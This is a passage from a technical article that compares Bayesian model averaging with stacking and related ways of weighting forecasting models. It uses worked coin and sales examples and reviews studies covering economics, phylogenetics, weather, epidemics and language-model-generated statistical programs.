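| 4 | Heads | 1/2 | 3/5 | 0.540 | 0.556 |
| Product | | 1/16 | 1/20 | 0.05625 | |

The unknown-bias model scores lower because two heads raised its probability of a third, and the next toss was tails. A different order of the same tosses would change the individual forecasts but leave their product at 1/20. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that, when the order of the data carries no information, the log predictive density is the only score of this kind whose total does not depend on the order. They also show that the log marginal likelihood equals a sum of cross-validation scores,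 one for each number of left-out observations, from one to all of them.

Leaving out all the observations means scoring the prior alone. Fong and Holmes calculate that a tenth of the terms in the sum come from forecasts that use, on average, less than 5 per cent of the data. The score gives these early forecasts as much weight as the latest ones, even though a forecaster with a hundred observations will never again forecast from two or three.

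### What the average is best at

Suppose that the data come from a model drawn according to the forecaster's prior probabilities, with parameters drawn from that model's prior. Under this process, no forecast that uses the same data has a better expected log score than BMA. Clarke and Yao note that BMA is also optimal under squared error. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, adds that its intervals are calibrated, so that over many repetitions of the process, 90 per cent intervals contain the outcome 90 per cent of the time.

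The guarantee is for an average over the prior, so it may not hold for a particular coin. BMA's expected log score on the next toss is 0.011 better than the fair-coin model's if the averaged forecast of 0.574 is the right probability, and 0.011 worse if the coin is fair. On the four tosses in the table, the total log score is −2.77 for the fair-coin model and −2.88 for BMA.

Whether or not any of the models is true, the total log score of BMA can fall below that of model $M_k$ by at most $-\log p(M_k)$ on any data set, where $p(M_k)$ is the model's prior probability. This holds because the probability that the averaged forecasts give the whole sequence, here ½ × 1/16 + ½ × 1/20 = 0.05625, is a sum that includes each model's marginal likelihood multiplied by its prior probability. With two equally probable models, the shortfall is at most 0.69, however long the sequence. The guarantee applies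 to forecasts made one step at a time, with the weights updated after every outcome. Another set of weights might still do much better than both BMA and the best single model.

Applied work sometimes cites the optimality result for weights it doesn't cover. Lawler and Shaby (2026), in *Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities*, combine six models of joint extremes, apply the method to two fire-weather indices, and cite BMA's optimality under the log score as a reason to average. But that result is for weights that are posterior probabilities, and theirs come from leave-one-out scores.

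### The width of a vague prior

Suppose the shop averaged 105 sales a week last year. One model fixes the long-run mean at 105, and the other leaves it free, with a normal prior centred on 105. Both assume noise with a standard deviation of 10, and the four weeks of new sales average 100 a week. The two models start out equally probable, and the table shows what happens as the prior on the free mean widens.

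| Standard deviation of the prior | Forecast of the free-mean model | Its posterior probability | Averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101.0 | 0.400 | 103.4 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 0.076 | 104.6 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 0.008 | 105.0 |

Widening the prior from 100 to 1,000 changes the free-mean model's forecast by only about 0.01 units but divides the model's probability by nine. People who choose a vague prior have no strong opinion about which of these widths to use. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about a parameter with a prior scale of 10 and a likely estimate between −1 and 1. Raising the scale to 100 or 1,000 divides the model's probability by roughly 10 or 100.

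The effect multiplies across parameters. If a model has five parameters that the others lack, widening the prior on each of them tenfold divides the model's marginal likelihood by about 100,000. Steel stresses that more data does not remove the effect. New observations can change the odds by a much larger factor, but the penalty for the wider priors stays the same size. A completely flat prior, like the one the shopkeeper first used for her long-run mean, leaves the model's probability undefined because the prior's height is an arbitrary constant that multiplies the marginal likelihood.

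Fong and Holmes show how the choice of prior can reverse a ranking of models. They generated 100 observations from a straight line and compared a constant, a line and a quadratic curve. If the three models start with equal probabilities, the paper's results imply a posterior probability of 0.62 for the line when the prior on its slope has a standard deviation of 0.3. When the standard deviation is 100, the line gets 0.12 and the constant, which is wrong, gets 0.88. They recommend fitting each model to an initial share of the data, such as 10 or 50 per cent, and scoring only its forecasts of the rest. When they did this, the line came first under every prior they tried. The score then depends on the size of the initial share, but this is easier to defend than depending on the tails of a vague prior.

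Another remedy is to set the prior's width by convention. The unit information prior, one of several that Steel reviews, contains as much information as a single observation. For the shop, its standard deviation is 10, as in the first row of the table. Steel also describes priors that treat the width as unknown and give it a distribution. These conventions prevent a careless choice of width from deciding the result, but the probabilities still depend on the convention.

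### All the weight on one model

Under broad conditions, if one of the candidate models is true, its posterior probability approaches one as data accumulate. If none is true, the probability usually still approaches one for the model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution. *Additive Bayesian variable selection under censoring and misspecification* (2019) proves this for a family of models of survival times.

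This happens because the odds between two models multiply with every observation. The two earlier forecasts of the shop's sales had the right mean but the wrong spread, 5 or 20 instead of 10. The wide forecast's expected log score is 0.49 better per week, so the typical odds in its favour are about 130 to 1 after ten weeks and 18,000 to 1 after twenty. BMA soon relies almost entirely on the wide forecast, which has an expected negative log score of 4.04. An equal mixture of the two would have a lower and therefore better score of 3.85, because the narrow distribution supplies the peak that the wide one lacks. BMA cannot settle on the equal mixture because its weights are the probabilities that each model is the true one, and here both are false.

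Posterior probability converges to the closest model only under certain conditions. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data whose noise varied from point to point and fitted linear models that assumed constant noise. As the sample grew, the posterior probability shifted to worse models with more and more variables. The data contained no outliers, so a routine check for extreme values would not have exposed the problem.

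### Overconfident probabilities

A weight near one is harmless if the model that receives it is much better than the rest. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, study a case where it is not. They toss a fair coin and compare a model in which heads has probability 0.4 with one in which it has probability 0.6. Long sequences usually push the posterior probability of one model close to one, although the models are equally wrong and a probability near one half seems more reasonable. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the second model by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, and the number of heads tends to move further from half the tosses as the tosses accumulate. The posterior probability lies between 0.01 and 0.99 only if the number of heads is within five of half, which happens in 27 per cent of sequences of 1,000 tosses and 0.9 per cent of sequences of a million.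 After a million tosses, the averaged forecast is therefore almost always close to 0.4 or 0.6, whereas equal weights would give exactly 0.5.

When two models put a fair coin's probability of heads at 0.42 and 0.6, the 0.42 model is less wrong and eventually gets nearly all the posterior probability. But after 1,000 tosses, the worse model still has a probability above 0.99 in 14.8 per cent of sequences, and this chance stays above 1 per cent until about 11,600 tosses. Yang and Zhu write that the method may become "overconfident before it becomes reliable". The problem arises only when the models err in opposite directions. It did not appear when Yang and Zhu compared 0.4 with 0.42, and the less wrong model won.

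Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why Bayesian methods in biology often assign probabilities near 100 per cent to evolutionary trees that contradict one another. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found similar behaviour in two other fields. One of their cases is a model of the economy by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters, which central banks have used as a starting point for their own. Smets and Wouters compared it with eight restricted variants, one of which had a posterior probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues built 1,000 new data sets by resampling blocks of the original time series and recalculated the probabilities for each. In 35 per cent of the data sets, one model had a probability above 0.99, but five different models reached that level in at least one data set.

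Their other case is a study of 25 people's brain scans, which gave a probability of 1.00 that speech enters a network of three regions through one particular region. In a noticeable share of resampled groups, the evidence was just as conclusive for a different region. Resampling only approximates what new data would show, but probabilities are a poor guide to which model to use if a mild change in the data can shift them from near-certainty in one model to near-certainty in another.

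For linear regressions with known noise, Oelrich and colleagues derive how much the log of the Bayes factor $B_{12}$ varies from one data set to another:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\log B_{12}) = \frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\lVert \hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_2 \rVert^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{2} \lVert H_1 - H_2 \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\sigma_*$ is the true standard deviation of the noise and $\sigma$ is the one that both models assume. The models' fits to the true means are $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$, and the matrices $H_1$ and $H_2$ turn data into fitted values. The variance is large when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when each has flexibility that the other lacks, and when both understate the noise. A short list of very different models is therefore especially risky, although it is also a natural way to cover a wide range of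 possibilities.

### Remedies for overconfidence

The most direct remedy is to replace a few models with one that includes them all. For example, a model with an unknown probability of heads includes the models that fix it at 0.4 and 0.6, and if the coin is fair, the posterior settles around 0.5. Yao and colleagues prefer this approach in principle, but acknowledge that building such a model can take a lot of thought and computation.

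When that is impractical, a forecaster can average the model probabilities over resampled data. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, draw $M$ observations with replacement from the original $N$, compute the posterior probabilities as if these were the data, and repeat about 100 times. The average is the bagged posterior:

$$p^*(M_k \mid D) \approx \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} p(M_k \mid D^*_b),$$

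where $D^*_b$ is the $b$-th resampled data set and $B$ is their number.

Suppose 1,000 tosses of the coin give 520 heads, an unremarkable result for a fair coin. The ordinary posterior odds favor the 0.6 model over the 0.4 model by about 11 million to 1. The bagged probability of the 0.6 model is about 0.90 if each resample has 1,000 tosses and 0.70 if it has 178, because many resamples contain more tails than heads and so favor the 0.4 model.

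Huggins and Miller prove that when two models are equally wrong and the sample is large, the ordinary posterior probability of either one is close to 0 half the time and close to 1 the other half. The bagged probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if $M = N$, and it approaches one half if $M$ grows more slowly than $N$ but faster than $\sqrt N$. They suggest $M = N^{0.95}$ by default and $M = N^{0.75}$ when the models are clearly wrong and data are plentiful. For 10,000 observations, these values are about 6,300 and 1,000.

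They tested the method on the DNA of 13 whale species and a hippopotamus, using five models of how sequences evolve. For each model they listed the most probable family trees, enough to cover 99 per cent of the probability, and measured how far the lists overlapped. With ordinary posteriors, the simplest model's list overlapped by 0.2 per cent with one of the others and not at all with the rest. With bagged posteriors, overlaps were typically 30 to 50 per cent. They also checked the bagged results against the trees that the most flexible DNA model had favoured, because posteriors spread over many trees can overlap without being accurate. All but one of the bagged posteriors still gave those trees substantial probability.

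Bagging takes about 100 fits per model, and the theory so far covers only independent observations, which excludes most time series. If one model is right, bagging also understates the evidence for it. There is less evidence about forecasts. Huggins and Miller's companion paper, *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors* (2019), reports better predictions when a model is badly wrong, but it bags the parameters of a single model rather than the weights of several.

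Overconfidence can also come from the list of models. Suppose the forecaster adds a third coin model, with a 0.5001 probability of heads, and gives all three models equal prior probability. The two nearly identical models then have a combined posterior probability of 71 per cent, and the averaged forecast falls from 0.574 to 0.548, though she has learned nothing new about the coin. She can prevent this by splitting one share of the prior between the duplicates. The statistician Edward George proposed "dilution" priors that do this systematically. One version, for regressions, multiplies a model's prior probability by the determinant of the correlation matrix of its variables. For two variables with a correlation of 0.9, the determinant is 0.19, so a model that includes both starts with much less weight.

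*Comparing and weighting imperfect models using D-probabilities* proposes weights based on each model's estimated divergence from a flexible reference model. These weights are less sensitive to priors than posterior probabilities are, and they spread over more models. The basic version weights model $k$ in proportion to $\exp(-n\,\mathrm{KL}_k)$, where $\mathrm{KL}_k$ is the model's divergence and $n$ is the number of observations. Two equally wrong models therefore get equal weights, which solves the fair-coin problem. But the exponent still grows with $n$, so any real difference in divergence eventually puts all the weight on one model.

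### The case for posterior probabilities

Steel, who defends BMA, compares it mainly with choosing a single model. He cites an analysis of capital punishment by Steven Durlauf and colleagues, who combined four modelling choices into 20 models. The estimated number of lives saved per execution ranged from −63.6 to 20.9, so reporting only one model would have hidden most of the uncertainty. In another example, a model of British inflation that David Hendry had reached by careful selection had a posterior probability below 0.1.

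Steel accepts that in economics the true model is rarely among the candidates. He interprets a model's prior probability as a belief that the model is a useful proxy for the process that generated the data, which avoids the contradiction of assigning a probability of being true to a model known to be false. He also quotes George's argument that averaging helps even when every candidate is wrong, because a mixture can approximate distributions that no single candidate can. This benefit disappears once one model has nearly all the weight.

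Defenders of the marginal likelihood can reply that its sensitivity to the prior is appropriate, because it evaluates the whole model, and a prior that puts most of its probability on absurd values is a bad part of a model. This reply is fair when the prior expresses real knowledge, but weaker when the prior is a default that nobody meant as a forecast.

The evidence that BMA forecasts well is strongest when there are many candidate models and they overlap, as in regressions with different subsets of the same variables. Oelrich and colleagues' formula implies that BMA is less overconfident in this case, because the models share much of their flexibility. Piironen and Vehtari's benchmark was an average of this kind, and on average it beat every selection method. However, Steel mentions anecdotal evidence that BMA can have a larger squared error than ordinary least squares when there are few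 variables.

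## Choosing model weights that minimise predictive loss

BMA weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, regardless of how accurate the combined forecast is. A forecaster who only wants a good combined forecast can instead treat the weights as the action and choose those whose mixture has the lowest expected predictive loss. When the loss is the negative log score, statisticians call this stacking of predictive distributions, or stacking for short.

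### Stacking step by step

The expected loss of a mixture depends on the distribution of future outcomes, which the forecaster doesn't know. As in leave-one-out cross-validation, she uses the past outcomes instead and scores each one with forecasts that did not use it:

1. Fit each of the $K$ models to the data separately.
2. For each observation $y_i$ and model $M_k$, calculate the leave-one-out density $p_{ik} = p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)$, usually by importance sampling from the single fit.
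3. Find the weights, none of them negative and together equal to one, that give the mixture the highest average log score:

$$\hat w = \arg\max_w \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \log\big(w_1\, p_{i1} + \dots + w_K\, p_{iK}\big).$$

4. Forecast with the mixture $\sum_k \hat w_k\, p(\tilde y \mid D, M_k)$, using each model's fit to all the data.

Suppose there are two models and four observations, with these leave-one-out densities:

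| Observation | Model A | Model B | 74% A and 26% B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.322 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.274 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.102 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.298 |
| Total log score | −6.17 | −7.20 | −5.92 |

Model A has the higher density on three of the four observations and the better total log score. But the third observation was very unlikely under A, and the log score penalises that heavily. Giving B the optimal weight of 26 per cent lowers the total by 0.47 on the other three observations and raises it by 0.71 on the third, so the mixture scores better than either model. The average log score is a concave function of the weights, so any local maximum is also the global maximum, and an ordinary optimiser finds it quickly.

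*Optimal Prediction Pools* (Geweke and Amisano, 2009) gives a test for whether a second model, B, should get any weight alongside a first model, A. The test takes the ratio of B's density to A's for each observation and averages the ratios. If the average is at most one, A alone is best. In the table the average is 1.59, so B gets some weight. In the shop example, the constant mean had the higher leave-one-out density in all four weeks, so every ratio of the trend's density to the mean's is below one and the trend gets no weight.

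If model A is true, the expected ratio of B's density to A's is exactly one, because A's density cancels and B's integrates to one. In the long run, B gets no weight. In a finite sample, however, the average ratio exceeds one about half the time, so stacking often gives B a little weight.

### From point forecasts to distributions

Stacking began with point forecasts. David Wolpert proposed it in 1992, and Leo Breiman studied different constraints on the weights in 1996. They chose the weights that minimise squared error,

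$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \sum_{i=1}^n \Big(y_i - \sum_k w_k\, \hat f_k^{(-i)}\Big)^2 ,$$

where $\hat f_k^{(-i)}$ is model $k$'s forecast of $y_i$ when fitted without it. Padhraic Smyth and Wolpert applied the idea to probability densities in 1998, and Yao and colleagues extended it to Bayesian predictive distributions and to any proper score.

In 2017, Tri Le and Bertrand Clarke connected stacking to Bayesian decision theory. They proved that, for squared error and the negative log score, the gap between a mixture's average leave-one-out loss and its expected loss on new data disappears as the sample grows. A forecaster in the M-open case can therefore come close to the best weights without writing down a reference model.

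Economists developed a similar method independently. In *"Optimal" combination of density forecasts*, Hall and Mitchell (2004) combined three forecast distributions for British inflation about a year ahead: one from the Bank of England, one from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), and a crude benchmark centred on the latest known inflation rate. They chose weights that minimised a test statistic for calibration, which measures how far the outcomes depart from the frequencies that the forecasts imply, and did not yet minimise a predictive loss.

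Over 42 quarters, the best weights were 27 per cent for the Bank, zero for NIESR and 73 per cent for the benchmark. NIESR had overstated the uncertainty because it based its margins on errors from a period of more volatile inflation. The test statistic was 0.72 for this mixture, 1.72 for the Bank alone, 2.55 for the benchmark alone and 2.18 for equal weights. When Hall and Mitchell recalculated the weights each quarter from the data available at the time, the statistic was 0.53 for the mixture and 0.68 for the Bank. That is a small difference over 27 overlapping forecasts. Good calibration also does not guarantee a low loss, because a very vague forecast can be calibrated.

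Mitchell and Hall (2005), in *Evaluating, Comparing and Combining Density Forecasts Using the KLIC*, used the Kullback-Leibler divergence both to judge and to combine forecasts. By 2007 they were choosing the weights that maximise the average log score of past forecasts. This is stacking with real-time forecasts instead of leave-one-out forecasts.

Geweke and Amisano called the result an optimal prediction pool and tested it on daily S&P 500 returns. They fitted six models to a moving window of 1,250 trading days and collected 7,324 one-day forecasts between December 1976 and December 2005. Some models with clearly worse log scores than the others still got positive weights, and the pools did substantially better than their best member. Weights calculated only from earlier forecasts gave almost the same score as weights calculated from the whole period.

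A worse model can improve a pool if it does relatively well on the days when the better models do badly, as model B did on the third observation. A weight therefore does not measure a model's quality. Geweke and Amisano prove that a model's weight can drop from positive to zero when the forecaster removes another model from the pool. They also point out that if two models have the same expected log score and neither is a special case of the other, neither can be the true model. The pool's lead over its best member is then a lower bound on how much a better model, perhaps one that nobody has written yet, could improve on that member.

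Amisano and Geweke later pooled three kinds of macroeconomic model and reported that the pool improved on the individual models by much more than Bayesian model averaging did.

### Eight wrong models

Yao and colleagues compare stacking with BMA in an example with no parameters to estimate. The data come from N(3.4, 1), a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The candidates are N(1, 1), N(2, 1) and so on up to N(8, 1), with equal prior probabilities. None of them is the true distribution, and the two closest to it are N(3, 1) and N(4, 1).

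Suppose the sample mean is 3.4. After n observations, the log odds for N(3, 1) over N(4, 1) are then n(0.6² − 0.4²)/2 = 0.1n. The odds are 2.7 to 1 after 10 observations and about 22,000 to 1 after 100. The table shows how much expected log score each forecast loses per observation relative to the true distribution.

| Forecast | Weight on N(3, 1) | Weight on N(4, 1) | Expected log score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
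| BMA after 10 observations | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.016 |
| BMA after 100 observations | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.080 |
| Best possible mixture | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.011 |

BMA's forecast gets worse with more data because its weights move away from the best mixture. BMA can also favour the worse of the two nearest models. After 100 observations, the sample mean is above 3.5 in 16 per cent of samples, and BMA then favours N(4, 1), which loses 0.18.

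The stacking weights approach those of the best mixture as the sample grows, but they have sampling error. After 100 observations, the estimated weight on N(3, 1) has a standard deviation of about 0.12, which adds roughly 0.005 to the expected loss. Stacking therefore loses about 0.016 per observation, a fifth of what BMA loses. After 10 observations, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.38, so the estimated weight is often zero or one, and stacking has no clear advantage. In simulations by Yao and colleagues with 500 repetitions, stacking likewise had the better log score except in extremely small samples.

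Even the best mixture is wider than the true distribution, with a variance of 1.24 instead of 1, because it averages distributions with different centres. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, suggests averaging the logarithms of the distributions' Fourier transforms instead, but does not test the idea. In this example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would then give N(3.4, 1) exactly.

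Stacking point forecasts would not be enough here, because minimising squared error only requires the weighted average of the eight means to equal the sample mean, and many sets of weights achieve that. For example, weights of 0.6 on N(3, 1) and 0.4 on N(4, 1) work, as do weights of 0.66 on N(1, 1) and 0.34 on N(8, 1). The second mixture has the right mean but very little probability near it, and its loss is about 2.9 per observation.

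### Duplicate models

If the forecaster has 15 observations with a mean of 3.4 and lists N(4, 1) as a candidate model more than once, the total BMA weight on N(4, 1) grows with the number of copies, as with the near-identical coin models.

| Copies of N(4, 1) | Total BMA weight on N(4, 1) | Expected log score lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.045 |

The second copy happens to help, because it moves the weight towards the best value of 0.38. Further copies eventually move it too far. In the simulations by Yao and colleagues, also with 15 observations, BMA's log score fell as they added copies.

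Adding copies of a model does not change the stacked forecast, because the forecaster can still form only the same mixtures. Only the division of weight among the copies is arbitrary. Yoo reads the simulation as evidence that stacking is robust to incorrect models in general and calls for theory to support this. The argument about copies does not apply to bad models that differ from the rest. Each of these adds another weight to estimate, which can make the forecast worse in a small sample.

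### Simulations with 15 predictors

Yao and colleagues also tested stacking on regressions. The outcome depended weakly on each of 15 independent predictors, which together explained 80 per cent of its variance. They compared seven methods, including stacking, BMA and selection of a single model by leave-one-out score or by marginal likelihood. They used samples of 5 to 200 observations, repeated each experiment 100 times and scored the forecasts on 200 new observations.

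In the M-open case, each of the 15 candidate models used only one predictor, so none was the true model. Stacking had the best log score at nearly every sample size. BMA did better than choosing one model, but its advantage disappeared in large samples as its weights concentrated on one candidate.

In the M-closed case, model $k$ used the first $k$ predictors, so the largest model was the true one. With a large sample, stacking and selection by leave-one-out score both put nearly all the weight on that model. BMA and selection by marginal likelihood did much worse, although BMA is designed for this case. They did worse because the prior on each coefficient had a scale of 10, while the typical coefficient was about 0.5, so the marginal likelihood heavily penalised every additional predictor. BMA is optimal only on average over its prior, and coefficients this small were not typical of that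 prior.

Stacking was unstable in the smallest samples, partly because of sampling error in the weights, as in the example with eight models. The leave-one-out densities were also unreliable, and Yao and colleagues found the approximation poor with fewer than five observations per parameter.

A mixture model is an alternative to stacking that estimates the weights and the models' parameters together. Yao and colleagues compared the two methods by combining three one-predictor models, using 4 to 50 observations. The mixture model took about 30 times as long and forecast worse than stacking. It had to estimate more at once, which is harder with so few observations. The experiment does not show which method is better in large samples.

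They also applied stacking to data on 3,020 households in Bangladesh that had to decide whether to stop using a well contaminated with arsenic. Most of the weight went to a model with flexible curves for arsenic and for the distance to a safe well. The simplest model still got 9 per cent, although the flexible one includes it as a special case. The flexible model had an implausible bend at very short distances, and mixing in the simple model flattened it slightly.

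### Pseudo-BMA

A cheaper method turns each model's leave-one-out score into a weight without any optimisation. It follows a proposal by Hirotugu Akaike in 1978 to weight models by the exponential of minus half their AIC. Pseudo-BMA does the same with the estimated elpd:

$$w_k = \frac{\exp\big(\widehat{\mathrm{elpd}}_k\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\widehat{\mathrm{elpd}}_j\big)} .$$

The name comes from replacing the log marginal likelihood in the BMA formula with the leave-one-out score. This removes most of the sensitivity to vague priors. For the shop, the constant mean leads by 1.04, so it gets 74 per cent of the weight and the trend gets 26 per cent.

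Pseudo-BMA still concentrates on one model as data accumulate. In the four-observation example, it gives model A a weight of 74 per cent, the same as stacking. If each observation appeared ten times, the stacking weights would not change, but the pseudo-BMA odds in favour of A would rise to about 30,000 to 1. The formula uses only each model's total score, so the weights do not depend on whether B does well where A does badly.

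Pseudo-BMA+ uses the Bayesian bootstrap to allow for uncertainty in the scores. In each draw, it recalculates every model's total score and converts the totals to pseudo-BMA weights. It then averages these weights over many draws to get the final weights.

With the 40 observations, pseudo-BMA+ gives A a weight of about 0.9, because the observations that favour B count more in some draws. The correction slows the concentration of weight on A but does not stop it, because if A really is better, its lead grows in proportion to $n$ while the uncertainty grows only in proportion to $\sqrt n$.

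In the regressions, pseudo-BMA+ consistently beat pseudo-BMA in the M-open case, and stacking beat both in large samples. Stacking also tends to give many models no weight. In an analysis of US Senate elections, the stacking weights were near zero for every model containing one of two closely related variables, while pseudo-BMA+ gave every model some weight. Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, with pseudo-BMA+ as a fast approximation or a starting point for the optimiser.

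### The weather method called BMA

Meteorologists use the name Bayesian model averaging for a method that is much closer to stacking. Adrian Raftery and colleagues published it in 2005 to turn several weather forecasts into one distribution. If $f_1, \dots, f_K$ are the forecasts of tomorrow's temperature $y$, the combined density is

$$p(y \mid f_1, \dots, f_K) = \sum_{k=1}^K w_k\, \mathrm{N}\big(y;\, a_k + b_k f_k,\, \sigma^2\big).$$

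The constants $a_k$ and $b_k$ correct each model's bias, and σ sets the width of the normal distribution around each corrected forecast. The forecaster estimates these from a moving window of recent forecasts and outcomes, 40 days long in the original study, and chooses the weights and σ that maximise the log score of the mixture over the window.

Like stacking, the calculation chooses the weights that maximise the log score of the mixture. It involves no marginal likelihood and no prior on each weather model's internal parameters. Unlike in stacking, the forecaster estimates σ together with the weights and scores the mixture on the same days that she used for the bias corrections. Reusing those days causes little overfitting, because each model needs only two constants and the weather models issued their forecasts before the outcomes were known.

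A longer window therefore doesn't by itself concentrate the weather weights on one model. Good results from the weather method also aren't evidence for weighting models by their posterior probabilities.

### Choosing the score to optimise

The weights can minimise any proper loss. With the CRPS, the loss of a mixture is

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{E}|X_k - y| - \frac12 \sum_k \sum_j w_k w_j\, \mathbb{E}|X_k - X_j| ,$$

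where $X_k$ and $X_j$ are independent draws from the forecasts of models $k$ and $j$. This is a quadratic function of the weights, and *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (2024) shows that finding the best weights is a convex quadratic problem, which standard software solves quickly.

The choice of score matters most when the candidate models are badly misspecified. *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* (2020) simulated pools with weights optimised for different scores and evaluated them on new data. When the models were badly misspecified, each pool optimised for accuracy in one tail of the distribution was the most accurate in that tail, and the pool optimised for the log score had the best log score. However, the pool optimised for the CRPS did not have the best CRPS. When the models were nearly right, the log-score pool did best on every measure, probably because the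 log score uses the data most efficiently. A forecaster who cares about extreme outcomes and distrusts her models therefore has good reason to optimise a score for the tails.

### Steadier weights for small samples

Two recent methods address the instability of stacking. Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization Using a Gibbs Posterior*, put a prior on the weights and update it with the loss. If $S_n(w)$ is the average loss of the mixture over $n$ past outcomes, the distribution of the weights is

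$$\pi_n(w) \propto \exp\{-\eta\, n\, S_n(w)\}\, \pi(w).$$

This is a Gibbs posterior, which replaces the likelihood in Bayes' theorem with a loss. The learning rate η controls how quickly the data override the prior π. The forecaster uses the average of the weights under this distribution.

For models A and B, with the negative log score as the loss, η = 1 and a flat prior, the average weight on A is 0.57, between equal weights and the stacking weight of 0.74. A Dirichlet(50, 50) prior, which strongly favours equal weights, would keep the average at 0.50. The prior matters less as more outcomes are observed.

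Wadsworth and Niemi use the CRPS as the loss. In 3,000 simulated epidemics with four forecasting models, a Dirichlet prior with every parameter set to 50 gave lower average losses in most weeks than a flat prior, BMA or equal weights. They then combined one-week-ahead forecasts for the 2023–24 season from FluSight, the influenza forecasting competition of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Their method had the lowest average CRPS in 31 of 53 regions, BMA in 17 and equal weights in none. These counts cover a single season and do not show how large the gains were. The comparison also leaves out ordinary stacking, so we cannot tell how much the prior contributed.

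The method of Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, starts from each model's optimism, $\mathrm{op}_k$. This is the amount by which the model's total log score on the data used to fit it exceeds its score on new data. Models that overfit less get larger starting weights, $w_k^{\mathrm{op}} \propto \exp(-\mathrm{op}_k)$. The final weights solve

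$$\min_w \; \sum_k w_k \log \frac{w_k}{w_k^{\mathrm{op}}} \;-\; \sum_i \log \sum_k w_k\, p(y_i \mid D, M_k).$$

The densities here come from models fitted to all the data, and the first term corrects for the resulting overfitting. With few observations, this term keeps the weights close to their starting values. The second term grows with the sample, so in large samples the solution approaches the best mixture, as in stacking.

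Vassend explains why pseudo-BMA-type weights concentrate on one model. These weights solve the same problem, except that the weighted average of the models' log scores, $\sum_k w_k \log p(y_i \mid D, M_k)$, replaces the mixture's log score. This average cannot exceed the best model's score, so under this objective a mixture gains nothing from models that make up for each other's mistakes.

In 1,000 simulated regression problems, exponential weights and Vassend's method gave much smaller squared errors than stacking when samples were very small. When samples were large, Vassend's method matched stacking, and both beat exponential weights. Vassend also combined six machine-learning models on 12 data sets and measured the negative log score, where lower is better. The average was 0.337 for his method, 0.341 for stacking and 0.344 for exponential weights.

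| Data set | Observations | Vassend's method | Stacking | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer | 65 | 0.270 | 0.287 | 0.272 |
| Fertility | 99 | 0.275 | 0.286 | 0.283 |
| Wine quality | 1,599 | 0.418 | 0.415 | 0.418 |
| Income | 30,161 | 0.326 | 0.321 | 0.345 |

Most of the gains come from the small data sets, and stacking was better on the two largest. On the income data, a gradient boosting model that used the six models' forecasts as inputs had the best result, 0.312. With that much data, a fixed weighted average can be too restrictive.

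### Stacking over space and time

Stacking can also replace a slow calculation within a single model. Models of climate over space and time often have a few parameters that the data determine poorly, such as the distance over which neighbouring places resemble each other. If the forecaster fixes these parameters, she can compute the rest of the posterior exactly. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (Presicce and Banerjee, 2026) fixes them at several sets of values, treats each set as a separate model and stacks the results. Because the data are a time series, it uses leave-future-out scores. Each month, the method takes each location and finds the weights that would have given its past one-month-ahead forecasts the best log score. It then averages the weights over the locations.

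They tested the method on monthly temperature, rainfall, wind and evaporation at 500 places in and around Europe. They fitted the models to 120 months and forecast the next 24.

| Weights | Root mean squared error | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic stacking | 1.918 | 2.247 |
| Fixed stacking weights | 1.930 | 2.302 |
| Single best model each month | 1.919 | 2.277 |
| Equal weights | 1.930 | 2.493 |

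The energy score extends the CRPS to several variables at once, and lower scores are better. The four methods had almost the same squared error because the candidates differed only slightly in one parameter. The larger benefit was speed, as the whole calculation took 36 seconds on a laptop, while a standard simulation of the full posterior took 64 hours and had a larger error of 2.215.

### Models written by a language model

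A language model can now write the list of candidate models that stacking needs. In Large Language Bayes, which Justin Domke proposed in 2025, the forecaster describes a problem in words and a language model turns the description into many small statistical programs. Software then fits each program to the data, and BMA combines the results. Nobody expects any of the programs to be exactly right, so this is an M-open problem.

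Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, replaced BMA with stacking. They used a lower bound on each leave-one-out density, because these densities are hard to compute for arbitrary programs, and added a penalty for moving far from the BMA weights. They generated 250 programs for each of three problems, which were predicting US counties' annual losses from hurricanes, from inland floods and from wildfires. Each problem had 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing.

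| Problem | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | Test log score, BMA | Test log score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

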